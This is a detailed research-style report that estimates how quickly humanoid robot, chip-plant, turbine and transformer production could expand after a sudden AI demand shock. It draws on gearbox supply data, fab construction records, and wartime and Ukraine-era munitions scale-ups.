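Without a demand shock, Denain and Rivière think reducer output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. With one, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, compared with nanometres for computer chips, and factories can make them without clean rooms.

Nabtesco allowed about four years to double its capacity. It planned to start building a new plant in autumn 2022, complete the building in September 2023 and reach full production in 2026, so most of the time was for equipment and increasing production rather than for the building. A company facing unlimited demand would surely move faster, but a tenfold increase in three years requires more than doubling output every year.

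Money should be a smaller obstacle. The plant's budget was about €360 million for an extra million reducers a year. At that price, enough capacity to supply cycloidal reducers for 10 million humanoids would cost about €14 billion, much less than the $100 billion the robots would cost at $10,000 each.

Chinese suppliers expect to grow much faster. EYOU Robot, a Shanghai company, sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expected to ship more than a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). That is one company's forecast, and a company can grow tenfold by taking business from others. In a forecast for all of China, shipments of strain-wave reducers for robots rise almost 15-fold, from 1.4 million to 20.7 million by 2030. If all of those went into humanoids, at the 12 per humanoid that the ceiling implies, they would be enough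 for 1.7 million of them.

The part whose current production capacity would support the fewest robots may not be the one that limits output three years into a build-out. McKinsey ranks parts by how hard it is to expand their production, and its order differs from Denain and Rivière's. It considers cycloidal reducers easier to scale because many industries already use them. Its high-risk parts include strain-wave reducers, planetary roller screws, force sensors and rare-earth magnets. Few companies make the roller screws, and each force sensor needs careful calibration that is hard to automate. China does about 90% of the world's magnet processing and refining, so an export restriction could stop robot production elsewhere even if the world had plenty of magnets.

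### A demand shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière use the factory delays and the supply of parts to estimate how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027.

| Type | Achievable | Plausible | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
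| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The lowest humanoid range is described as "clearly achievable". The middle range requires reducer makers to expand aggressively and several waves of factories to open on schedule. Producing more than 15 million humanoids would take unusual luck, and probably simpler hands. Drone production can grow sooner because small workshops can make drones, but propellers and possibly chips would eventually limit it.

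The humanoid ranges closely follow the assumptions about how much reducer production can grow. Four times the present ceiling of 500,000 is 2 million, and 10 to 30 times is 5 to 15 million. If the parts list is right, a different estimate of how fast gear makers can expand would change the forecast almost in proportion.

The lowest range is also a cautious estimate of a demand shock's effect. Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production will be doubling every nine months by the end of 2027. If that pace continued for three more years, production would reach 3.2 million a year without a shock. Reaching 1.5 million a year would require a doubling time of about a year, and reaching 10 million would require one of just over six months.

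The middle ranges for humanoids and quadrupeds are harder to reach together. At six planetary reducers per humanoid and four per quadruped, production would require 62 to 120 million reducers a year, or 21 to 40 times present output. Much of that range exceeds the 10- to 30-fold expansion that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. Unless designers find a way to use fewer of these gearboxes, manufacturers would probably have to make fewer of one kind of robot to make enough of the other.

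### Hands and redesign

The demand in this scenario is for robots that can do most manual tasks, but the parts list is for a low- to mid-range humanoid with simple hands. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that better hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. Their example is Tesla's Optimus, which they say has about 50 actuators (motor units that move joints) in each hand, but that figure seems to be for both hands together. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body and 50 in the hands, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) reports 25 in each forearm, where they move the fingers by pulling on tendons.

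The tripling still holds with the lower figure, since adding 50 reducers to the basic humanoid's 22 or so makes about 72. If the extra 50 were all strain-wave reducers, current output would supply about 190,000 humanoids a year instead of a million. Finger gears are also much smaller than the rest, so existing production lines might not be able to make them.

Complete hands are scarce too. Pei cites Chinese market data showing shipments of about 19,000 dexterous hands in 2025 and a forecast of 70,000 for 2026. Three million humanoids would need six million hands, more than 300 times 2025 shipments. In a November 2026 note, J.P. Morgan listed hands among the main bottlenecks for humanoids, along with actuators, the robot's "brain" and production capacity (reported in Shah, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*, 2026).

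Denain and Rivière reply that warehouses and light manufacturing, where they expect the earliest demand, don't need fully dexterous hands, and that robots with good software can do precise work with simple grippers. The electronics company Xiaomi examined 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 independent joints grasped objects stably 15 to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15. Pei cautions that this is a manufacturer's own study. If it is roughly right, simple hands would be good enough for many jobs, where the first few million robots could work, but robots with such hands would be poorly suited to replacing most manual workers.

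Engineers can also change how they make a scarce part. The German supplier Schaeffler plans to mass-produce strain-wave reducers from 2027 by pressing the metal into shape instead of cutting it, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). The company says that pressing takes seconds instead of minutes and reduces costs by more than 25% and material use by over 75%. It has supplied more than 2 million pressed strain-wave gearboxes over ten years, drawing on experience in the car industry. If the gears last as long in robots, the maximum output of strain-wave reducers could rise much faster than the record of conventional gear plants suggests.

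### Robots and AI in the factories

Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that build other robots, and expect them to speed up production only after the first few waves. Their count supports that view, because other inputs run out before labour. If 120,000 people can run the factories for 10 million humanoids a year, replacing them with robots would save money but add little output. Todd made a similar point on LessWrong, although he thought robots might help by keeping factories open around the clock. The gain would come sooner if robots could do the skilled work of making gears and setting up machine tools.

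In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. They expect growth to accelerate once robots can replace those people. In a simple example, automated factories can build copies of themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them do so. The number of factories then doubles every 2.5 years.

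AI that designs products and manages factories could matter earlier because it needs no robots, but Denain and Rivière's estimate leaves it out. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the build-out 2 to 10 times faster than in the past, which would cut his 17-year path without car factories to between 1.7 and 8.5 years. One LessWrong commenter expected production to reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter cited the rocket company SpaceX as evidence that management matters, since it seemed to move about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin under the same physical limits.

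That comparison makes a severalfold improvement over a slow company believable, but a superintelligent manager would have to beat the fast companies by a similar factor. Some of the work cannot go much faster, however good the manager is. McKinsey notes that new strain-wave gear production needs long qualification cycles, and a gearbox that must last for years in a robot needs wear tests. Engineers can shorten the tests by running the gears harder or testing many at once, but AI cannot do all of the testing in simulation until it can predict wear reliably.

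## How long factories, chip plants and power supplies take to build

If demand for robots or chips rises suddenly, output cannot rise much until new plants open, and construction records are the most direct evidence of how long that takes. The recorded time for a single project depends on whether it is measured from the company's announcement or from groundbreaking, and whether it ends at the first trial product or at full output.

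Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, according to Denain and Rivière. That excludes the planning beforehand and the increase in output afterwards. The factory is famous for being built unusually fast, so it is a poor guide to the typical case. Denain and Rivière say that new Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months. Their lower figure of six to nine months is for a case with massive demand and unlimited money.

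Western companies can avoid much of their delay of two years or more by converting an existing plant. Denain and Rivière give 8 to 10 months for Ford's conversion of its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles. A new factory in China takes about as long as an American conversion, so converting old plants saves less time there. This suggests that most of the time in a fast project goes into the production line, since engineers have to install and test the equipment, work out the process and train the workers whether or not the building is new.

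### Chip plants

Chip plants, known as fabs, take longer. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) compiled the records of 635 plants, and *GATE* bases its two-year delay on them. The plants took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the Americas. American projects slowed from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwanese projects took 642.

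These averages are probably a little low. VerWey included only plants that were producing by the end of 2020, so the sample leaves out abandoned projects and slow ones that started late in the decade. The averages also exclude the time spent on design and most permitting. Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, counts from permitting and design to the first wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made). Semiconductor Digest reports Exyte's figures as 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. Exyte's example from Taiwan, a very large fab, took about 20 months.

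C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new chip plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full output. In July he gave a figure of five to seven years on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but that includes developing a new generation of chip technology. A company responding to a demand shock could copy an existing process, so three to five years is the better estimate.

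TSMC's site in Arizona shows how much a chip plant's measured build time depends on which milestones it is measured between. TSMC (2020) announced the first fab in May 2020 and reported in 2021 that construction had begun. The first production tools arrived in December 2022, when TSMC (2022) also announced that it had started building a second fab.

| | First Arizona fab | Second Arizona fab |
|---|---|---|
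| Construction under way by | October 2021 | December 2022 |
| First production tools | December 2022 | Late 2026 |
| Original target for production | 2024 | 2026 |
| Latest target after delays | 2025 | 2028 |
| Start of volume production | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Second half of 2027 (planned) |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from its announcement to volume production, but only about two from the arrival of its tools. Fortune (2024) reports that TSMC could not find enough skilled staff to install the equipment and postponed full production to 2025. Commercial production nevertheless began in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan, so the plant narrowly met its original target. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the plant was still increasing its output in July 2026.

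TSMC finished building its second Arizona fab in April 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council, but scheduled the first tools for the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half later. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* described tools being installed by early December. Wei has said that production usually starts about a year after tools arrive, SemiWiki reported. If the tools had been ready in April 2025, the fab might have met its original target of starting production in 2026.

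Fitting out clean rooms may explain some of the wait, but part of it was probably a business decision. When American customers asked for chips sooner, TSMC moved the start of production from 2028 to the second half of 2027. Intel also finished the shell of a fab in Arizona some time before it began installing tools in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Recorded build times therefore probably overstate how long a chipmaker would need if it could sell everything it made.

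A demand shock could also cause delays by making chipmaking tools scarce. One of ASML's most advanced lithography systems fills 40 freight containers, and in late 2022 the backlog for such machines was years long. TSMC said in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, because it works with toolmakers well in advance. That helps with planned growth, but a chipmaker surprised by the threshold would not have ordered the extra tools early.

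### Turbines, transformers and the grid

Much of the wait for power equipment comes from order backlogs. In December 2026 GE Vernova, a large American maker of gas turbines, was selling delivery slots for 2030, 2031 and 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. Its German competitor Siemens Energy had sold out until its 2028 financial year, S&P Global reported.

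Jaffe (2026) put GE Vernova's turbine orders and reservations at 116 gigawatts (GW) in August. That is nearly six years of production at 20 GW a year, the rate the company expected to reach in the third quarter of 2026. It plans to reach 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). At that rate of growth, output would double in about seven years. GE Vernova (2026) says its turbines in service total 720 GW. Building that much capacity again would take 24 years, even at 30 GW a year.

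If other manufacturers expand at a similar pace, gas turbines will contribute little to the four-year doubling of electricity that Binder estimates. But GE Vernova based these plans on the orders it expects, and it says it is not capping output at 30 GW. It expects to have installed about 80% of the equipment for that expansion by the end of 2027, and new machines take 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output. So turbine makers could probably expand faster if they were sure that demand would last.

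Lead times can lengthen when demand surges, as they did for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. The average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Power Magazine reported that by mid-2025 the wait was 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. A forecast based on the 2021 lead time would have been too short by a year and a half.

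The shortage may be easing. Power Peak Digest reports that an analysis by the research company Rystad Energy found lead times had largely stopped rising and could fall as factories expand between 2026 and 2028. Transformer makers respond slowly to demand partly because they have to wait for factory equipment. An executive at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy said in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that this equipment can take two to four years to procure, especially for large transformers.

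Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than getting any of this equipment. In a survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA), manufacturers reported waits of two to three years for cables, up to four for large transformers and more than five for direct-current cables. Yet permitting remains the main cause of delay in transmission projects, according to the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical American power plant project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from its grid connection request to commercial operation.

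Suppose the threshold is reached unexpectedly at the end of 2027 and companies place all their orders in January 2028. If today's lead times still apply and chipmakers already have sites and permits, what they ordered would be ready at very different times.

| Ordered in January 2028 | What stops the clock | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Robot factory in China | Trial production | July 2028 to January 2029 |
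| Robot factory in the West | Trial production | January 2030 or later |
| Chip plant | Completion of the plant | 2030 to early 2031 |
| Chip plant | High-volume output | 2031 to early 2033 |
| Large transformer | Delivery | Mid-2030 to early 2032 |
| Gas turbine from GE Vernova | Delivery in the first unsold slot | 2033 |

The turbine date is based on GE Vernova's expectation that by the end of 2027 it will have sold its slots through 2032. Robot factories could open years before chip plants and turbines ordered on the same day were ready. Until then, robot makers would have to outbid other buyers for chips and electricity.

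### Forecasting from finished projects

Many of these dates are plans, and large projects often run late. Reference-class forecasting, which the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed for infrastructure, corrects for this. The forecaster divides the actual duration of each finished project of the same type by its planned duration, then multiplies the new project's planned duration by the resulting range of ratios. If half of past projects overran by at least 20% and a tenth took at least twice as long as planned, a project planned for 24 months has a median forecast of about 29 months and a 10% chance of taking 48 months or more.

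Overruns depend heavily on the type of project. Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) gives average cost overruns of 1% for solar power, 16% for fossil-fuel power stations, 62% for buildings and 120% for nuclear power. These figures don't measure delays, although late projects usually cost more. Solar farms do well partly because builders install the same small unit thousands of times. A company that builds twenty identical robot factories should also get better with practice, while the first plant to use a new process is more likely to run late.

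A few very large overruns can raise the average far above the typical result. Information technology projects in Flyvbjerg's data overran their budgets by 73% on average, but the 18% with overruns of 50% or more averaged 447%. The other 82% must therefore have averaged about 9% under budget. A forecaster who applied the 73% average to every project would be too pessimistic about most of them and far too optimistic about the worst.

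This long tail delays a build-out less if the plants are interchangeable. If 10 out of 100 robot factories open years late, the other 90 still provide nine-tenths of the planned output. But if the only plant that makes a necessary gearbox opens late, none of the factories can finish robots until it does.

### Waiting for the slowest input

A data centre cannot run until it has a building, chips and electricity. If each has a 70% chance of being ready within two years, and the three are independent, there is only a 34% chance that all of them will be ready by then (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). For the data centre to have a 70% chance of opening within two years, each would need about an 89% chance of being ready.

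| Inputs needed | Each 70% likely to be on time | Each 90% likely | Each 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 90% |

Delays are rarely independent. A shortage of electricians, for example, can hold up both the building and its power connection. Inputs that tend to be late together also tend to be on time together, so the chance that all three are on time is higher than the figure in the table. If a single cause were behind every delay, all three would be on time in 70% of cases.

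Substitutes also help, as Christiano argued when he objected to multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps. Suppose the data centre can run on either the grid or its own generators, and each has an independent 70% chance of being ready. There is then a 91% chance that at least one will be ready, which raises the chance for the whole site from 34% to 45%.

A plant can't open until its slowest input is ready, so speeding up the others does not bring the opening forward. If constructing the building takes one year and getting electricity takes three, finishing the building in six months still means the plant opens after three years.

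### What makes projects faster

Money helps a single buyer more than it helps the whole industry. Customers often pay 20% to 25% of the price of a gas turbine as a deposit to reserve a slot, according to GE Vernova (2026), but while the factories are full, each reserved slot makes other customers wait longer. Even large payments do not guarantee fast delivery. GE Vernova has collected more than half the price of nearly 8 GW of equipment for a SoftBank project in Ohio, but it does not expect substantial shipments until 2028 and 2029.

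Building many plants at once adds more capacity each year but doesn't make the first plant open sooner. TSMC is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, but Wei still allows two to three years for each new fab. To increase output sooner, the company is converting tools from an older generation of chips to a newer one and getting more wafers out of existing plants. As with Ford's conversion, the amount of suitable equipment that already exists limits the gain.

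Working around the clock shortens individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes slow fab construction in America partly to the lack of 24-hour work and partly to permits. Permitting a large fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. If a waiver removed all of that time from Exyte's 38 months, 20 to 26 months would remain, close to the Taiwanese example.

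VerWey's records suggest that permitting waivers would save less time than this. He measures from the start of construction, after most of the permitting, and American fabs in the 2010s still took nine months longer than Taiwanese ones. Some permitting also overlaps with design work that the company would have to do anyway.

Developers can use temporary power instead of waiting for a grid connection. The AI company xAI says it built its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an existing factory and ran mobile gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. Like Tesla Shanghai, this project is well known because it was unusually fast. The method also depends on small turbines, which would run short if every developer tried to use them at once.

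Companies have had less success shortening the time between installing chipmaking tools and reaching full output. Wei says there are "no shortcuts", though he was answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make his own chips, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. But TSMC's first Arizona fab needed about two years after its first tools arrived, and Intel is allowing a similar time for its new fab.

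All of these records come from projects run by people, so they don't show how fast AI could build. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte attributes Taiwan's speed largely to experience. Drawings there leave out about half of what a Western drawing includes, because the builders already know what to do. If AI could supply that knowledge to American projects, they might move from 38 months toward 20. Blaschitz also recommends testing a digital model of the whole fab before building it, which better AI should make easier.

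Going much faster than Taiwan would require shortening the physical tests as well. A wafer of advanced chips takes roughly three months to pass through a fab, so engineers who need to see finished chips before making the next change get about four attempts a year. They can test individual steps sooner and try many variations at once, and AI could choose better variations. But some faults appear only in the finished chip.

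## War and emergency production as a guide to speed

Denain and Rivière studied how fast a whole industry grows when many companies build at once, which records of single plants do not show. They looked at six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product, and compared the annual multiplier before and after the shock. In the table below, the fourth column shows the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it. The last column shows what annual production of humanoid robots would be if it started at 200,000 and grew for three years at each case's rate after the shock.

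| Case | Before | After | Ratio | Humanoids a year after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 18 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 20 million |
| Small drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 460,000 |
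| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1 million |

Denain and Rivière take ratios of 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. Synthetic rubber is far above this range because American industry built up from almost nothing over four years, with massive government funding. Drones are below it, at 1.32. That figure looks too low for the small attack drones it is meant to describe, since their production began in artisan workshops and rose to more than 2 million a year. It is close to the recent trend for drones of all kinds, so it may reflect the wider market.

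To apply the range to humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that at the end of 2027 production reaches 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months, which multiplies output by about 2.5 each year. A demand shock would raise that annual multiplier to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, the world would be making roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million. The same method gives 15 to 60 million four-legged robots a year. Their count of parts and factories gave a lower plausible range of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year.

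The result depends as much on the trend before the shock as on the shock itself. Sustained for three years, a ratio of 1.4 makes output 2.7 times as large as it would have been without the shock, and a ratio of 2.2 makes it 10.6 times as large. If production kept doubling every nine months, it would reach 3.2 million without a shock. If the trend slowed to a doubling every 18 months, production would reach only 800,000 without a shock and 2 million to 8.5 million with one.

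The top of the range also requires production to grow 5.5-fold every year, faster than in any of the six cases. Using the historical growth rates directly, as in the last column, avoids this problem but gives a range too wide to be very useful. American tank production offers some support for using ratios, because it was already growing 2.6-fold a year and still accelerated. But this is a single case, and the table doesn't show how much each multiplier depends on its start date.

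### American aircraft before and after Pearl Harbor

Britain and France began ordering American planes in the spring of 1938, before President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940 and before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the US air force's official history, their orders in 1939 and 1940 brought the peak of American production forward by as much as a year. Pratt & Whitney, one of the two main engine makers, quadrupled its capacity between May 1938 and May 1940.

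| Date | Floor space of US aircraft plants, in millions of square feet |
|---|---|
| January 1939 | 9.5 |
| January 1940 | 13 |
| January 1941 | 25 |
| January 1943 | 117 |
| December 1943 | 175 |
| December 1944 | 167 |

On these figures, floor space peaked two years after Pearl Harbor, three and a half years after Roosevelt's speech, and more than five and a half years after the first foreign orders. May 1940 is the best starting point for comparison with a surprise AI threshold. Starting at Pearl Harbor would leave out 18 months of preparation. Another chapter of the history, *Production Planning and Organization*, notes that the United States took no further decisive steps to rearm in the eight months between the German attacks on Poland and France.

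Even after May 1940, work started slowly. In June Congress cut the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress voted the money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. The deadlock lasted until October, when Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years. Many companies and banks still found the risk too great, so the government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants during the war.

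When Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, none of the new combat-plane factories authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Production in the first year of the war relied on older plants that had been enlarged. A new assembly plant took an average of 18 months from the start of construction to produce its first acceptable plane, and 31 months to reach full operation. Extending a working plant took about 21 months.

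Converting a car-engine factory to make aircraft engines took about 23 months, as long as building a new engine plant, because the special machinery took as long to make as the building. Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year relies on car makers having switched to planes and tanks within a few years. They did switch that quickly, but much of their aircraft production came from new government-funded factories. They built well over half of the country's aircraft engines, which are fairly similar to car engines, but only Ford and one division of General Motors assembled planes on a large scale.

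Car companies had also understated how much they could convert. They said during 1940 and 1941 that only 10% to 15% of their machine tools could make munitions, but by June 1942 about two-thirds were in use for war work. In 1940 the companies were enjoying their best sales in a decade and did not want to stop making cars. A survey of car makers today might understate their ability to make robots for the same reason.

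Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan tried to build four-engine B-24 bombers the way Ford built cars. Ford planned to make 200 complete planes and 150 kits of parts a month. It delivered its first bombers in September 1942, but averaged only about 80 complete planes a month until the end of 1943. In September 1943, air force officials suggested that the government take over the plant's management. When Senator Harry Truman visited to investigate the delays, Ford's managers blamed design changes, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Production peaked at 428 planes a month in August 1944, almost two years after the first delivery, and the plant produced a greater weight of airframes that year than any other American plant.

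In December 1942 the new aircraft plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20% of capacity or less, so a shortage of factory space was no longer what held the industry back. The official history attributes the low output to poor management and shortages of materials and labour, among other difficulties. Much of the growth in output came from using space better. The weight of military airframes produced rose more than 40-fold between 1940 and 1944, while floor space rose about eightfold, so each square foot yielded roughly five times as much. Before the war most plants had worked little more than one shift and built planes largely by hand.

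Aircraft production fell short of the politicians' schedules. After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt demanded 60,000 planes in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943, according to the blog Weapons and Warfare, but even in 1944, the best year, factories produced only about 96,000. Weak demand does not explain the early shortfall. *Allocation and Distribution of Aircraft* puts production at almost 300,000 planes between July 1940 and August 1945, and says that demand exceeded supply for most of that time. The 125,000 target was still useful as a signal to build capacity for very large numbers, and anyone forecasting robot production should read company targets in much the same way.

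### Artillery shells since 2022

Shell production shows how fast industry can grow when a government pays for expansion without putting the economy on a war footing. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army was making about 14,000 standard 155 mm shells a month. A shell, which is a forged steel body filled with explosive, is a far simpler product than a bomber or a robot.

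The Army and the Pentagon announced several targets for 155mm shell production, so their plans can be compared with results. Ukrainska Pravda's *US increase artillery production sixfold to help Ukraine* (2023) reported the first target. Federal Times' *US Army eyes sixfold production boost of 155mm shells used in Ukraine* reported a more cautious plan two months later, and Hurd's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production* (2023) reported a more ambitious one that November. Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025) reported that by July 2025 output had been flat for nearly a year and the Army had postponed its main goal.

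| Target announced | Shells a month | Due | Output at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 90,000 | Early 2025 | 40,000 |
| March 2023 | 24,000 | Late 2023 | 28,000 |
| November 2023 | 60,000 | Summer 2024 | 40,000 |
| November 2023 | 100,000 | End of 2025 | 36,000 to 56,000 |
| July 2025 | 100,000 | Spring 2026 | 36,000 |

The Army met only the lowest of these targets, 24,000 shells a month by late 2023. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the Army's armaments chief still expected to reach the 100,000 target only a few months late.

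Sources disagree about output in early 2026. The Army's head of acquisition told Congress in February that the Army could make 56,000 shells a month (Breaking Defense, *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags*, 2026). The Pentagon's Inspector General later put the March figure at 36,000. Over about four years, the higher figure implies that output grew by a factor of 1.4 a year and the lower one by 1.26, both well below the 1.7 that Denain and Rivière give for the United States and the European Union together.

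European growth accounts for the difference, if officials' figures are right. NATO's secretary general said in August 2025 that Europe's annual capacity was six times what it had been two years earlier, according to Ukrinform's *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold*. The EU's defence commissioner put output at over 2 million shells a year in Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). Polskie Radio's *Europe’s 155mm shell output seen hitting 2 million in 2027* (2025) repeats a Polish newspaper's estimate that Europe would reach that level a year or more later. Capacity is easy to confuse with deliveries, and a multiplier calculated from capacity will be too high.

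In the United States, the Inspector General called the steel bodies "the limiting factor" for the 100,000 goal (Army Times, 2026). Officials had earlier worried about explosives, as Roaten reported from the opening of a new plant in Mesquite, Texas, in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*. But the Army now expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, more than the steel plants can supply. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives figures for each of the four plants that make the bodies.

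| Plant | Planned, bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The Army's plan to make 100,000 shells a month required all four plants to reach their targets, but only one did.

The Mesquite plant failed because the contractor, a division of General Dynamics, tried to save time by adapting machinery designed for an older type of shell, which was available sooner than new machinery for the current type. Army officials called the project "a high-risk, high-reward opportunity" (Altman, 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*). They placed the order in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made one usable part. General Dynamics is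 now replacing the equipment. The other three plants should together reach 71,000 shell bodies a month by September 2026, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), but the Inspector General gave no new date for reaching 100,000 a month.

Rheinmetall built faster in Germany, opening a shell plant in Lower Saxony in August 2025 after 15 months of construction, according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands*. It plans to make 140,000 shells there in 2026 and reach the full rate of 350,000 a year in 2027. Even in this quick project, reaching full output is expected to take about as long as construction did. The company's target date for making 1.5 million shells a year across all its plants has moved from 2027 to 2030, according to Grosswald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity*.

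France doubled its shell output from 30,000 a year in 2022 to 60,000 in 2026 and wants to reach 150,000 in 2029. Despite high demand for shells, the only French company that can forge shell bodies went into receivership in October 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). Robot makers that depend on small gearbox or screw companies could also see a supplier become insolvent, although a buyer facing unlimited demand would have good reason to rescue its suppliers.

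### Vaccines made before approval

Covid-19 vaccines are a more distant comparison, and Denain and Rivière leave them out of their main table. An annual multiplier can't be calculated for a product whose production starts at zero. But the case shows what happens when buyers pay for production before they know whether the product works.

The US government's Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, aimed for 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. It paid companies to prepare factories and make doses during the clinical trials. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December, and deliveries began within days. The seven months from the start of the programme to the first deliveries are a better guide to the speed of scale-up after a surprise AI threshold than the few days between authorisation and delivery.

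Pfizer and its partner BioNTech planned to make up to 100 million vaccine doses by the end of 2020, but halved that target in November. They then expected to make up to 1.3 billion in 2021, and made over 3 billion. Part of the increase came from a working biotechnology plant in Marburg that BioNTech bought in the autumn of 2020. The plant was making vaccine by February 2021, a much quicker conversion than those of wartime car factories.

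Other producers did far worse under the same pressure. AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses to the European Union in the first three months of 2021, a quarter of what the EU said it was due, after a plant in Belgium had low yields. In Baltimore, a contractor that the US government had paid to reserve capacity contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses.

Operation Warp Speed could tolerate failures because it backed six vaccines and needed only one or two to succeed. A robot maker can reduce its risk in the same way by using competing gearbox suppliers.

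### How far the comparison holds for robots

The six cases in Denain and Rivière's table are not a random sample, since a list of fast expansions is unlikely to include a product that never grew. Higgins Aircraft spent more than $23 million of government money on a wartime plant in New Orleans that made two cargo planes. More recently, a contractor delivered only 1.5% of the new tank shells due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*).

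Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, corrected for this kind of selection by comparing four guided weapons, including some whose production barely rose. The Pentagon ordered Stinger anti-aircraft missiles within weeks of getting the money in 2022. But it had not bought any for 18 years, some parts were no longer sold, and most of the skilled assemblers had retired, so deliveries were not due until at least mid-2026. Production of Javelin anti-tank missiles rose by 14% in two years, although the manufacturer had aimed to double it. Production of the more complex Patriot interceptor doubled.

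Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis explain the difference. This is encouraging for humanoid production, since manufacturers already have working production lines and growing orders, but less so for any robot that needs a new kind of hand or sensor. Four weapons are too few to rule out other explanations, but they show that production of a simple product doesn't always grow quickly. The slow growth in American shell production is further evidence of this.

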